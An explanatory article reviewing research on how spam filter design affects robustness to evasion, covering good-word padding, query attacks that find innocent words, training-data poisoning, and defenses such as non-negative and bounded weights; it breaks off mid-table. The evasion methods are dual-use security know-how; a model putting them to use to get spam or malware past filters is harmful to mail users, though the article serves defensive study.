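# How classifier expressivity affects robustness to adversarial spam text

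## Spam classifiers, expressivity and the ways a message can be altered

A spam filter is a program that decides whether to deliver each incoming message or set it aside as unwanted bulk mail. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a survey of the field, defines spam as unwanted communication that its sender means to deliver to an indiscriminate target despite measures to stop it. Legitimate messages are called ham. The definition of spam implies a contest in which senders change their messages to get past filters, and filter makers change the filters in response.

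Spam filters vary widely in complexity. Naive Bayes, a statistical method popular since the late 1990s, adds up evidence word by word, while some recent filters are language models with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. A classifier's expressivity, or capacity, is the range of functions from text to label that it can represent. A common claim is that simple probabilistic filters resist crafted inputs but miss reworded spam, and that expressive models do the reverse. Whether this is right depends on what a filter computes and how a sender can alter a message without making it useless as spam.

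### From message to verdict

A filter first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It then uses the tokens to compute features, which are numbers that describe the message. The most common scheme, the bag of words, has one feature for each word in the vocabulary. The feature's value is either the number of times the word occurs, or 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. This scheme discards word order. Other features keep more information. Cormack describes bigrams (pairs of adjacent words), character n-grams (typically runs of three or four characters) and tagged words that separate "money" in the subject line from "money" in the body. Features can also record properties of the message other than its words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, give examples from the open-source filter SpamAssassin,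 which has features for a subject line all in capitals and for a message with little text relative to its images.

The classifier turns the features into a score, higher for messages that look more like spam, and labels a message spam if its score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of all ham that the filter labels spam, and the false negative rate is the share of all spam that it labels ham. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. For ordinary mail, Cormack puts the typical chance that a random spam message outscores a random ham message at about 99.9% or higher. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles messages that a sender has altered with the filter in mind.

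Blocking ham is also usually worse than passing spam, since most people would rather delete an advertisement than lose a letter. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, express the difference as a number λ. If blocking a ham message is λ times as bad as passing a spam message, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed λ to 1. They tested a naive Bayes filter on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With λ at 1 and its best settings, the filter caught 82.8% of the spam, and 99.5% of what it blocked was spam. They also tried λ = 999, a value from earlier work that suits a filter that deletes blocked mail. At that value, the best settings blocked no ham but caught only about 63% of the spam. A higher threshold also means that a spammer has to alter a message less to get it past the filter.

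Androutsopoulos and colleagues make another observation that matters for everything that follows. What makes a message spam is the act of mailing it blindly to thousands of people, and the text does not contain that act. A text classifier works because spam tends to have its own topics and its own manner of writing. The sender can change the manner and keep the act. (Deployed filters usually consult other evidence as well, such as blacklists of sending machines, so a message whose text gets past the classifier may still fail on other grounds.)

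### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

The aim of naive Bayes is the probability that a message is spam, given its words. Bayes' rule rewrites this as the probability of those words among spam, times the overall share of spam, divided by the probability of the words in mail of any kind. The same rule applies to ham. Dividing the spam version by the ham version cancels the common denominator and leaves the odds:

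P(spam | message) / P(ham | message) = P(spam) / P(ham) × P(message | spam) / P(message | ham)

The last ratio is the difficulty. Almost every message is new, so no training set holds enough copies of it to count. Naive Bayes gets around this with an assumption: within each class, words occur independently of one another. The probability of the message is then the product of the probabilities of its words, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

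log-odds of spam = log( P(spam) / P(ham) ) + Σ log( P(word | spam) / P(word | ham) )

The sum adds up the weights of the words in the message. A word's weight is positive if the word is more frequent in spam and negative if it is more frequent in ham. Training consists of counting the spam and ham messages that contain each word. In an example of Cormack's, "money" occurs in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and in 5 of 1,000 ham messages. Its presence therefore gives odds of 20 to 1 for spam, a weight of 3.0 in natural logarithms. Its absence has little effect, because 900 spam and 995 ham messages lack the word, which gives odds of 0.9 to 1 and a weight of −0.1. Many filters therefore ignore absent words.

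Words missing from some or all of the training data need special handling. If a word occurs in the training spam but never in the training ham, its ham frequency is zero and that word alone would decide the classification, so implementers add a small constant to every count. If a word occurs nowhere in the training data, the usual solution, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, is to drop it from the sum. These details vary between filters. In *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras (2006) compare five versions of the method and complain that the literature does not always acknowledge that there is more than one.

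The independence assumption in naive Bayes is known to be false. In Cormack's example, "sildenafil" is far more likely to appear in a message that also contains "Viagra", the brand name of the same drug. Naive Bayes counts both words in full, as if they were independent evidence. As a result, its probabilities are often far off, although its classifications are usually adequate when the threshold is set at even odds.

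Logistic regression, also called maximum entropy, computes a score of the same form:

log-odds of spam = b + Σ β(word) · x(word)

Here x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The constant b replaces the log of the class shares, and β replaces the log of the frequency ratio. The two classifiers differ in how they get their weights. Jurafsky and Martin call naive Bayes a generative classifier, because it models how each class would produce a message, and logistic regression a discriminative one, because it is trained only to tell the classes apart. Discriminative classifiers are often more accurate.

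Cormack gives a simple training procedure for logistic regression. All weights start at zero. For each training message, the program computes the current probability of spam, p, and adds δ · (label − p) to the weight of every word in the message, where the label is 1 for spam and 0 for ham and δ is a small step size. A spam message that scores 0.3 raises the weight of each of its words by 0.7δ, while one that scores 0.99 raises them by only 0.01δ. The program repeats this until the weights settle.

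Because p depends on every word in the message, the update to each weight depends on the other words' weights. If two words always occur together, their weights receive identical updates, and the sum of the two settles near the weight that one word would have had alone. O’Connor (2020) writes in *Logistic Regression Classifiers* that correlated features do not "double count".

Both methods are linear classifiers, meaning the score is a weighted sum of the features. Given the same vocabulary, they can represent the same set of filters, so they are equally expressive. If one withstands an attack better than the other, the difference must be due to the weights learned in training.

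### A toy filter

A naive Bayes filter with six words and invented frequencies illustrates the arithmetic. Spam and ham are equally common, so the first term of the sum is zero. The filter blocks a message when the odds of spam exceed 1, or equivalently, when the log-odds exceed 0. It ignores absent words and any word outside the table.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of ham containing it | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
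|---|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 20% | 1% | 20 | +3.00 |
| free | 30% | 10% | 3 | +1.10 |
| meeting | 1% | 20% | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| report | 2% | 10% | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| restructure | 1% | 2% | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| complimentary | 1% | 1% | 1 | 0.00 |

For the message "refinance free", the ratios multiply to 20 × 3 = 60, so the odds are 60 to 1 that the message is spam, a probability of about 98%. In logarithms, the two weights, 3.00 and 1.10, add up to about 4.1, and the filter blocks the message.

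To get the same offer delivered, the sender has to lower the message's spam log-odds by 4.10, either by removing words that raise them or by adding words that lower them. If the threshold were 999 to 1, or 6.91 in log-odds, the message would pass unchanged.

### Three senses of expressivity

One filter can be more expressive than another in at least three senses, and the common claim about simple and expressive filters tends to conflate them.

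A spam classifier is limited by what its features record. Two messages with the same features get the same score, whatever the model and however long it is trained. "The bank will pay you" and "You will pay the bank" contain the same five words once each, so a word-count filter, which records which words occur or how often but not their order, cannot tell them apart. Bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) would separate them, but they also multiply the number of features, and many pairs are so rare that the training data offers little evidence about them.

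A model can also be limited in which functions of its features it can represent. Naive Bayes and logistic regression can only add weighted features and a constant. Suppose that messages containing exactly one of two words are spam, and that messages containing both or neither are ham. No choice of weights produces this rule. If β₁ and β₂ are the weights, b is the constant, and a positive sum means spam, the rule requires β₁ + b > 0 and β₂ + b > 0, so β₁ + β₂ + 2b > 0. It also requires b ≤ 0 and β₁ + β₂ + b ≤ 0, so β₁ + β₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which contradicts the previous inequality.

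The example is artificial, but the restriction behind it matters in practice. In an additive filter, a word contributes the same amount to the score of every message in which it occurs. "Meeting" lowers the toy filter's score by 3.00 whether the rest of the message is an agenda or a loan offer. A model with interactions could count "meeting" as evidence of ham except when "refinance" is also present.

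A classifier can represent interactions among words without representing their order. A decision tree that splits messages on one word at a time is an example. An additive model over bigrams captures a little of both, but only for neighbouring words. Neural networks that process the tokens as a sequence can in principle represent long-range order and complicated interactions, though a given network may not learn them from its training data.

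Cormack reports that a bag of words commonly has more than 10,000 features and may approach a million, with one weight for each. A naive Bayes filter can therefore have many parameters and still only add up weights. In neural networks, more parameters do widen the range of functions the model can represent, but large models are also usually pretrained on general text before they are trained on labelled spam. A pretrained model may already have learned that "complimentary" can mean "free". The toy filter has only its own counts for "complimentary", which are exactly neutral.

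Replacing naive Bayes with a large language model changes the features, the form of the function, the number of parameters and the pretraining at once. When the two behave differently under attack, the comparison alone does not show which of these changes caused the difference.

### Evasion and its limits

Evasion means altering a message at delivery so that an already trained filter passes it, whereas poisoning targets the training data. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed that an attacker needs to control only a small part of that data. They added messages full of ordinary vocabulary, correctly labelled as spam, to the training set of SpamBayes, an open-source filter. The everyday words gained spam weight, and the retrained filter began to classify legitimate mail as spam. With 101 such messages added to a training set of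 10,000, most users would have been better off without the filter. The messages were enormous, so the attacker's share of the words was far larger than 1%. The same ordinary words can also help a spam message pass the filter at delivery, when the weights are already fixed.

In an evasion attack, unlike a poisoning attack, the altered message must still achieve the spammer's purpose. Cormack stresses that spam must carry a payload, such as a link, a telephone number or the name of a product, and somebody has to read it and act on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its classification of attacks on machine learning that an attacker can change the pixels of an image by amounts too small to notice, whereas changing text means replacing whole words or characters while keeping its meaning.

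Within this constraint there are four main kinds of alteration, which differ in how much of the original text survives.

In a good-word attack, the sender adds words typical of legitimate mail and leaves the original text in place. Every feature that counted towards a spam classification is still there, but the added words introduce features that count against it.

A sender can disguise words while keeping them recognisable to a person by misspelling them, inserting punctuation or substituting look-alike letters. For a filter whose tokens are whole words, this replaces the incriminating word with an unknown one, though filters that split text differently may still pick up fragments. Cormack notes that people, and filters built on other techniques, can often recognise such tricks as peculiar to spam, so disguise can also backfire.

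Synonym swapping replaces a word with another real word of similar meaning. Unlike a misspelling, the substitute probably has its own weight, so the sender gains the difference between the two weights. The toy table includes "restructure" and "complimentary" because they can replace "refinance" and "free".

A full paraphrase changes a message's vocabulary, sentence structure, order and tone, and may leave only the payload in its original wording. Like a synonym swap, it is a meaning-preserving rewrite because the offer or request stays intact.

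In all four cases, the alteration changes the filter's verdict but not the message's meaning. A filter withstands an alteration if its score stays the same or moves too little to cross the threshold. A word-count filter gives the same score to a message however its words are ordered, so a sender can't evade it by shuffling sentences. But it also gives the same score to the two sentences about the bank, which differ in who is paying whom. A filter whose score never changed would be impossible to evade, but it would also be useless. An ideal filter would respond to changes of meaning and to nothing else. Real filters fall short of this in different ways, some by missing changes of meaning and others by responding to changes that preserve it.

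How well an evasion works also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the weights, and can work out which change lowers the score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit messages and see the resulting score, or sometimes just the verdict. NIST treats white-box attacks as a worst-case test and black-box attacks as the more practical threat, with grades of partial knowledge in between. It also describes how an attacker without full access can train a substitute model, craft the attack on that, and rely on the altered message to fool the real target as well.

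Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified messages that the filter misclassifies after an attacker alters them. The same filter can have a low rate against an attacker who guesses and a high one against an attacker who reads its weights, so two rates are comparable only if the attackers had similar knowledge and a similar number of attempts. Real spammers have also had good access to filters. Cormack reports that they routinely installed common ones, such as SpamAssassin, on their own machines and tested their messages against them before sending.

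## Added innocent words, naive Bayes and logistic regression

A good-word attack on the toy filter needs only two added words. The message "refinance free" starts with odds of 60 to 1 for spam. Adding "meeting", whose ratio is 0.05, cuts the odds to 3 to 1, and the filter still blocks the message. Also adding "report", whose ratio is 0.2, cuts them to 0.6 to 1, and the message passes, even though "refinance" and "free" still count in full. In logarithms, the two words add −3.00 and −1.61 to a score of 4.10, which leaves −0.51.

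Because the filter adds up weights, "meeting" and "report" lower the score of any message by 4.61, so they get any blocked message that scores below 4.61 past the filter. The sender doesn't have to know which of his own words raise the score. He can paste one list of good words with enough total weight into everything he sends until somebody changes the weights. Graham-Cumming (2004), in the mailing-list post *spam classification breaker*, attributed such attacks to the naivety of Bayesian filters, which count a good word wherever it appears. This applies equally to logistic regression.

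The sender's difficulty is finding the words, since he can't normally see the table.

### The dispute over random words

Spammers at first guessed which innocent words to add. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003), an early promoter of Bayesian filters, described messages padded with random dictionary words and others with a passage from a book or news article attached. He reported that neither trick worked very well on his filter, which was still catching over 99.7% of his spam. Most of the random words had never occurred in his mail, so they counted as roughly neutral. The borrowed passages didn't look like spam but also had little resemblance to his mail.

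In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed two tests he had presented in 2004 against the open-source filter POPFile. In the first, he padded a short spam message with random words, and POPFile let through only 0.04% of the variants. In the second, the attacker got feedback from a web bug (a remote image that shows the sender when a message has been opened) in each message, and a second Bayesian filter learned which added words were associated with delivery. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

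A test from the same year produced a different result for random words. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu took one very short spam message, an advertisement for spyware removal, and made 1,000 variants of it at each of several lengths of padding. CRM114, an open-source filter, caught every one. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", labelled 22 variants spam and 978 unsure when 100 dictionary words were added. With 400 dictionary words, it labelled 858 variants ham. Fewer words were needed when they were common English words, and with 100 of these SpamBayes labelled 943 variants ham. When Wittel and Wu added the original message to the training data, that number fell only to 735.

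Wittel and Wu suggested that the conflict with Graham-Cumming's result came from different training mail or different scoring. Graham-Cumming mentions the criticism that Wittel and Wu's test messages had minimal headers, which deprived the filters of evidence they normally use. CRM114's success is also hard to interpret. Graham notes that it uses multi-word patterns, and Wittel and Wu thought the added common words might have formed sequences typical of spam. But they also trained CRM114 differently, only on its own mistakes, so the richer features may not explain its success.

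Random padding changes a purely additive filter's score by the number of added words times their average weight. That average depends on the training mail and could well be negative in one filter and positive in another.

### Guessing and querying

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured that average for two large filters and then tried better attacks. They trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on the same 500,000 messages, labeled by volunteer Hotmail users. The filters had almost 290,000 features, including words in the subject and body and properties of the headers. They tested the filters on another 10,000 messages from the following week and from different users. When each threshold was set so that the filter blocked 10% of the ham, logistic regression had 31% fewer false negatives than naive Bayes.

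Few users would accept losing 10% of their legitimate mail, although labelling errors account for part of that figure. Lowd and Meek briefly tried a 5% false-positive rate and found the filters more vulnerable, as expected with a higher threshold. Getting spam past a filter in ordinary use would probably take fewer added words than they report.

To compare the two filters, they rescaled each one's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. On this scale, adding words whose weights total −1 to every blocked spam message gets half of them past the filter.

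Adding random dictionary words backfired because their average weight was positive in both filters. On average, 132 of them would move a message one point closer to spam under naive Bayes, as would 555 under logistic regression. Lowd and Meek attribute this to spammers having already padded their messages with random words, which made such words more typical of spam than of ham.

Frequent words did better, but a sender using lists of the most common words in news articles, in written and spoken English and in Usenet postings would have to add between 845 and 2,110 words to get half the blocked spam past the filter. Lowd and Meek's best guesses came from ranking words by how much more frequent they were in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam. With the most effective list for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against logistic regression.

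An attacker who can submit test messages needs far fewer words. Lowd and Meek's simple query attack starts with a legitimate message that passes the filter and a spam message that doesn't. It turns the legitimate message into the spam message one word at a time until the filter blocks it, which produces a message just over the spam threshold. The attacker then adds each dictionary word to that message in turn, and any word that gets it through is a good word. The best attack also collects words that raise the spam score and tests good words against them. If the message passes with both words added, the good word has the larger weight. The attacker can find the strongest good words by repeating this comparison.

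Lowd and Meek's results for each kind of attack, in words needed to free half of the blocked spam, were these:

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Logistic regression: words | Logistic regression: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best list without queries | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Simple query attack | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best query attack | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Once the attacker can query the filter, logistic regression is easier to evade than naive Bayes, even though it is more accurate. Even the simple attack on logistic regression needs only 20 added words, fewer than the best attack on naive Bayes. Whether the number of queries is practical depends on the size of the mailing. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for getting ten million past a filter, but 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

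### A few very large weights

The filters' weights explain the difference between them. On the rescaled measure, the most negative weight was −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in logistic regression. Adding two words of weight −0.63 would get half of the blocked spam past logistic regression, while naive Bayes would require at least eight words, even if each had a weight of −0.13. The average negative weights were almost identical, at −0.024 in naive Bayes and −0.023 in logistic regression. But logistic regression had more words with weights far from the average, and the best query attack searches for those words.

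The two training methods may explain the difference, although Lowd and Meek did not test this explanation. Naive Bayes counts overlapping evidence in full, so a typical spam message scores far above the threshold, and any single good word has a small effect by comparison. Logistic regression avoids this double counting, and it keeps adjusting its weights while it makes errors. Each ham message that looks a lot like spam pushes down the weights of all its words, and if one of those words rarely occurs in spam, almost nothing pushes its weight back up. The resulting large negative weight corrects real mistakes on unaltered mail, but it also lets a spammer get a message past the filter by adding very few words.

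Large weights are a concern outside spam filtering too. Globerson and Roweis (2006) warn against assigning too much weight to any single feature, particularly where the features' distributions change over time. The common precaution is regularisation, which penalises large weights during training and so spreads the weight more evenly. Lowd and Meek's logistic regression was already regularised, at the strength that gave the best accuracy on held-out mail. When they strengthened the regularisation by cutting the assumed variance of the weights from 0.1 to 0.01, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words.

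That means the best query attack needs roughly 14 to 18 words instead of 9, still far fewer than the 29 for naive Bayes. The attacks also needed more queries, but at most three times as many. Lowd and Meek thought that even stronger regularisation might help further but would reduce accuracy on unaltered mail. The form of the penalty also matters. According to *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, a penalty chosen to suit the kind of attack can make a linear classifier far more secure.

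### Learning the boundary from verdicts

The query attacks above search for a list of words that works on many messages. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), a companion paper, examines how close an attacker who sees only the filter's verdicts can get to the smallest change that gets one particular message past the filter. The size of a change is the number of words added or removed.

Their algorithm again starts from a legitimate message that passes, and treats it as a heavily changed version of the spam message. It then reduces the number of changes by undoing any single change, or replacing any two with a different one, if the message still passes. When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

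The proof relies on additivity, meaning that a given change lowers the score by the same amount in every message, as it does in a linear filter. Suppose another passing version had fewer than half as many changes. Its most powerful change would have to lower the score by more than the two weakest changes in the current version combined, so the algorithm could have swapped those two for that one. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

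An attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the filter to evade it, and evading it is easier. Lowd and Meek show that deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's classification of a message is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

In tests on the Hotmail filters, the algorithm did better than its guarantee. More than half of the results were within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and the worst was 50% above it. With a vocabulary of 23,000 English words, the median message needed 23 changes to pass naive Bayes and 10 to pass logistic regression, while the hardest message needed 723 and 49. The median run took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against logistic regression. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut these to 25,000 and 10,000 but required a few more changes. These figures exclude the runs that failed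 at the start, 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for logistic regression. The algorithm needs a pair of nearly identical messages, one blocked and one passed, and in those runs swapping words in the message body never produced such a pair.

Attackers don't have the same guarantee against more expressive filters. Lowd and Meek give the example of a logical rule that passes exactly two messages. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. So expressivity can, in principle, make the boundary hard to find. But such a filter would be useless for email, and the example doesn't show that the non-linear filters people train in practice are hard to search.

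### Retraining

A list of good words helps a spammer only while the filter's weights for those words stay the same. Lowd and Meek padded the spam in half of their test set with random words from a list of 1,000 that a query attack had found, adding words until each message passed. If 100 words weren't enough, they left the message unchanged. They then added the padded messages to the training data with their correct labels, duplicated them to give them more influence, and retrained both filters, which is a simple form of adversarial training.

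Before retraining, the simple query attack cut the amount of spam blocked by 62.5% for naive Bayes and 99.8% for logistic regression. The best attack cut it by 87.2% and 99.9%, respectively. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had originally blocked unpadded spam. Lowd and Meek concluded that logistic regression depends more on frequent retraining, since the attacks hurt it more when it wasn't retrained.

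The attacker in this experiment kept using the old list. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, also found that retraining helps. After they added 30 good words to half of the training spam, good words made their filters more likely to catch a message. But they note that this works only if later spam contains the same words as the attacked messages in the training set. Lowd and Meek hoped that filters could be retrained faster than spammers could find new lists.

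Retraining can also hurt legitimate mail by giving ordinary words spam weight, which was the goal of Nelson and colleagues' poisoning attack. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 study by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Graham-Cumming also recommends denying spammers any feedback, for instance by disabling remote images, since a query attack can't work without it. That may protect a private filter, but it does little for one that spammers can install on their own machines, or for a mail provider where anyone can open an account. According to Lowd and Meek, making some verdicts random doesn't help much either, because the attacker can repeat each query and average the answers. In 2005 they knew of no effective remedy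 except frequent retraining. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) later blocked the attack by ruling out negative weights.

### Resistance to which attacker

Naive Bayes loses its advantage when the attacker has to guess which words to add. With Lowd and Meek's frequency-ratio lists, getting half the blocked spam through took 112 to 257 added words against naive Bayes and 149 to 735 against logistic regression, depending on the source of ordinary English. Naive Bayes calculates its weights in nearly the same way as a frequency ratio, so an attacker with similar text can approximate them without querying the filter. Logistic regression sets the weights of all words jointly, so simple counts probably predict them less well.

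Jorgensen and colleagues also found, on different mail, that naive Bayes lost more accuracy on spam than logistic regression. They sorted 36,674 messages from a public collection by date, split them into batches, trained the filters on each batch and tested them on the next. Their attacker had no access to the filters and chose from a list of 1,000 words that were much more frequent in ham than in spam. When 500 of these words were added to half of the spam, the share of all spam caught fell from 98.4% to 50.0% for naive Bayes and from 98.6% to 56.7% for logistic regression. A filter that missed every padded message would still catch about 50%, because the other half of the spam was unaltered. When they gave the attacker full knowledge of the training set and the features, and padded all of the spam, neither filter caught more than 6% of it.

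An attacker's knowledge also depends on whose mail trained the filter. The Hotmail filters were the same for everyone. Graham argued in 2002 that a filter trained on one person's mail is much harder to beat, because its best words are the names of friends and the vocabulary of that person's job, which spammers can't know. But spammers can sometimes find these words. Graham-Cumming looked at the uncommon words that appeared near his own email address in public, and around 40% of them were good words for his filter. Collecting such words for every recipient is still more work than reusing one list. This protection comes from the training data, whichever of the two classifiers is used.

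Naive Bayes resists added good words better than logistic regression does if the attacker can query the filter, but in most of these tests it does worse if the attacker can only guess. Expressivity can't explain either result, since the two classifiers are equally expressive. Naive Bayes also isn't strong in absolute terms, because adding 29 well-chosen words lets through half of the spam it would otherwise block.

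Comparisons with more expressive models also have to account for differences in training and features. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* (2025) reports that irrelevant text, hidden from the reader, is still widely used in malicious email. In *PhishSigma++* (2026), Shang, Wang and colleagues padded phishing messages until harmless text made up 80% of the body. They measured F1, which combines the share of malicious mail caught with the share of blocked mail that is malicious, and runs from 0 to 1. A Bayesian filter that scores individual tokens fell to 0.02, while DistilBERT, a small pretrained neural network, fell to 0.73. This result runs against the common claim that more expressive models are less robust, although the attacker did not adapt the padding to either model.

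The score of Shang and colleagues' own detector fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, and its final step is a linear classifier. The detector relies largely on how parts of the message relate to each other, such as whether the sender's domain matches the brand named in the message, rather than on counts of every word in the body. Adding prose does little to change these relationships.

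## Changing a simple classifier so that added words stop working

A good word gets spam past a linear filter because the word has a negative weight. Retraining changes which words have negative weights, but the spammer can find the new ones. A more direct remedy is to train the filter so that no weight can be negative.

### A filter without good words

In a linear filter, adding a word changes the score by that word's weight. If every weight is zero or more, no added word can lower the score, so a blocked message stays blocked no matter which or how many words the sender adds, even if the sender knows all the weights. The constant b in the score has to be negative, since otherwise an empty message would count as spam. The filter blocks a message when the weights of its words add up to at least |b|.

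In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues trained logistic regression with non-negative weights by resetting any negative weight to zero after each ordinary training step. Words typical of ham end up with a weight of zero, so they don't affect the classification. They still help set the threshold during training.

In the toy filter, setting the negative weights to zero leaves "refinance" at 3.00 and "free" at 1.10. With a threshold of 2, the filter blocks "refinance free", which scores 4.10. Adding "meeting" and "report" used to lower that score to −0.51, but now doesn't change it.

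The cost falls on ham that contains a spam word. A banker's note with the words "refinance meeting report" scored −1.61 in the original filter, which delivered it. In the constrained filter it scores 3.00 and gets blocked. Raising the threshold above 3 would save the note, but it would also let through any spam whose only suspicious word is "refinance". (Proper training would adjust the remaining weights and the threshold together, but it would face the same choice.)

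The constraint makes the filter less expressive because it rules out most linear filters. The same argument works for any classifier, linear or not, that is monotone, meaning its score never falls when a feature is added. A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its units' outputs never fall as their inputs rise. Such a network can represent some interactions, for example by counting "refinance" and "free" together as stronger evidence of spam than the sum of their separate effects. It can't represent the rule that messages with exactly one of two words are spam, since adding the second word would have to lower the score.

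### The price on real mail

Fleshman and colleagues tested the constraint on two public mail collections from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), with 37,822 messages from 2006 and 75,419 from 2007. About two thirds of each collection is spam. The features recorded which of the 10,000 most common words appeared in a message. The attacker knew every weight and added the words with the most negative weights.

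| Filter | Accuracy without attack | Share of spam caught | Share of blocked mail that is spam | Added words that free all the spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 7 |
| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | 91.2% | none work |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% | none work |

The accuracy figures understate the damage to legitimate mail. If the test messages had the same mix of spam and ham as the full collections, the constrained filters blocked about 15% of the ham in 2006 and 7% in 2007, compared with about 5% and well under 1% for the ordinary filters.

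Fleshman and colleagues think a small loss of accuracy is worth accepting because the ordinary filters fail completely under attack. For mail, whether it is worth accepting depends on how many spammers attack. If only the spam caught matters, the constrained filter does better once about 17% of the spam contains the right seven words in the 2006 mail, or about 6% contains the right four in the 2007 mail. Fleshman and colleagues also suggest running both models and switching to the constrained one at signs of an attack. This would limit the loss when there is no attack, but it requires a reliable way to recognise attacks.

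Jorgensen and colleagues had tried something similar on the 2006 collection in 2008, removing all words typical of ham from the vocabulary before training logistic regression. Adding good words no longer had any effect, but the filter caught at most 72.3% of the spam. The non-negative filter caught 82.0%, but it used 10,000 words instead of 500 and different training batches, so its higher catch rate may not come from keeping ham words during training.

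The constraint also worked for detecting malicious software, where attackers can append harmless content to a program without changing what it does. An ordinary linear classifier, whose features were short byte sequences, missed every malicious file once the attacker added the 41 most harmless-looking sequences. With the constraint, no addition let a malicious file evade detection, but accuracy without attack fell from 95.5% to 91.1%. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, missed 95.4% of attacked files without the constraint and 0.6% with it.

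That 0.6% should have been zero, but MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with an end-of-file marker, and it had learned to treat that marker as slight evidence of malware. The appended section replaced some of the markers, so the attack removed evidence as well as adding it. A spam filter could have the same weakness if it divides each word's count by the message's length, or if it reads only the beginning of a message and the sender puts the innocent text first.

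### Spreading the weight

A less drastic approach keeps negative weights but makes each of them small. *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009) proposes distributing weight as evenly as possible over the features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) includes a method called averaging. It trains a linear classifier on a random subset of the words, with all other features set to zero in the training data, then repeats this with many random subsets and averages the resulting weights.

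Averaging works because strong words tend to take weight away from weaker ones that occur in the same messages. When a random subset of words leaves out a strong one, the classifier relies more on the weaker ones, so their weights grow. The average of several linear classifiers is also a linear classifier, so averaging changes the filter's weights but not what it can represent. The method takes longer to train but no longer to run.

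Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, instead put a hard limit on the size of every weight. Changing K binary features can lower a linear score by at most K times the largest absolute weight. If the limit is 0.5, for example, a message that scores 4.10 above the threshold needs at least nine changes to get past the filter. They train a support vector machine, another linear classifier, with an extra step that moves any weight outside the limits back to the nearest limit.

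They tested this on Android apps rather than mail, with 10,000 features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. Each classifier's threshold allowed 1% false positives, and the attacker knew all the weights. The ordinary classifier's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed. The limited classifier's fell that far only after fifteen, though it was slightly lower without attack. They also averaged 50 classifiers, each trained on half the features. This had the best detection rate without attack, over 96%, but did worse than the limited classifier under attack. Its largest weight was about 1, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary classifier and 0.5 for the limited one.

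The limits can differ for positive and negative weights. When Demontis and colleagues tuned them for both accuracy and security, they got a tighter limit for features typical of harmless apps, and attackers then did better by removing features than by adding them. A lower limit of zero would give the non-negative classifier. A negative lower limit only raises the number of words a spammer has to add. With enough added words, the message has nearly the same features as a legitimate one, so no classifier that uses those features can separate the two.

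### Judging a message by its worst part

Good words work because the filter adds them to the same total as the spam words. Jorgensen and colleagues divided each message into parts and labelled it spam if any part looked like spam. This is multiple-instance learning, in which the training labels apply to whole groups of examples and not to each example. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the individual parts are spam, then

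P(message is ham) = (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · …

A logistic regression with one set of weights computes p, the spam probability, for each part of a message, and training adjusts the weights to fit the labels of whole messages. A part full of good words has a p near zero, so its factor, 1 − p, is close to 1 and can't cancel out a suspicious part. The method therefore depends on keeping the good words and the spam words in separate parts.

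The simplest way to divide a message, split-half, cuts it in the middle. Another, split-term, divides the words into spam-like, neutral and ham-like parts, based on how frequent they are in spam and ham. In the toy message "refinance free meeting report", the spam-like part would be "refinance free", which still scores 4.10 no matter how many words like "meeting" the sender adds. Two other methods, split-projection and split-subtraction, compare the message with the average spam message and the average ham message.

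They tested these methods in the same way as ordinary logistic regression, with 500 good words added to half of the spam. They set each threshold so that 90% of the blocked mail was spam.

| Filter | Spam caught, no added words | Spam caught, 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Split-half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
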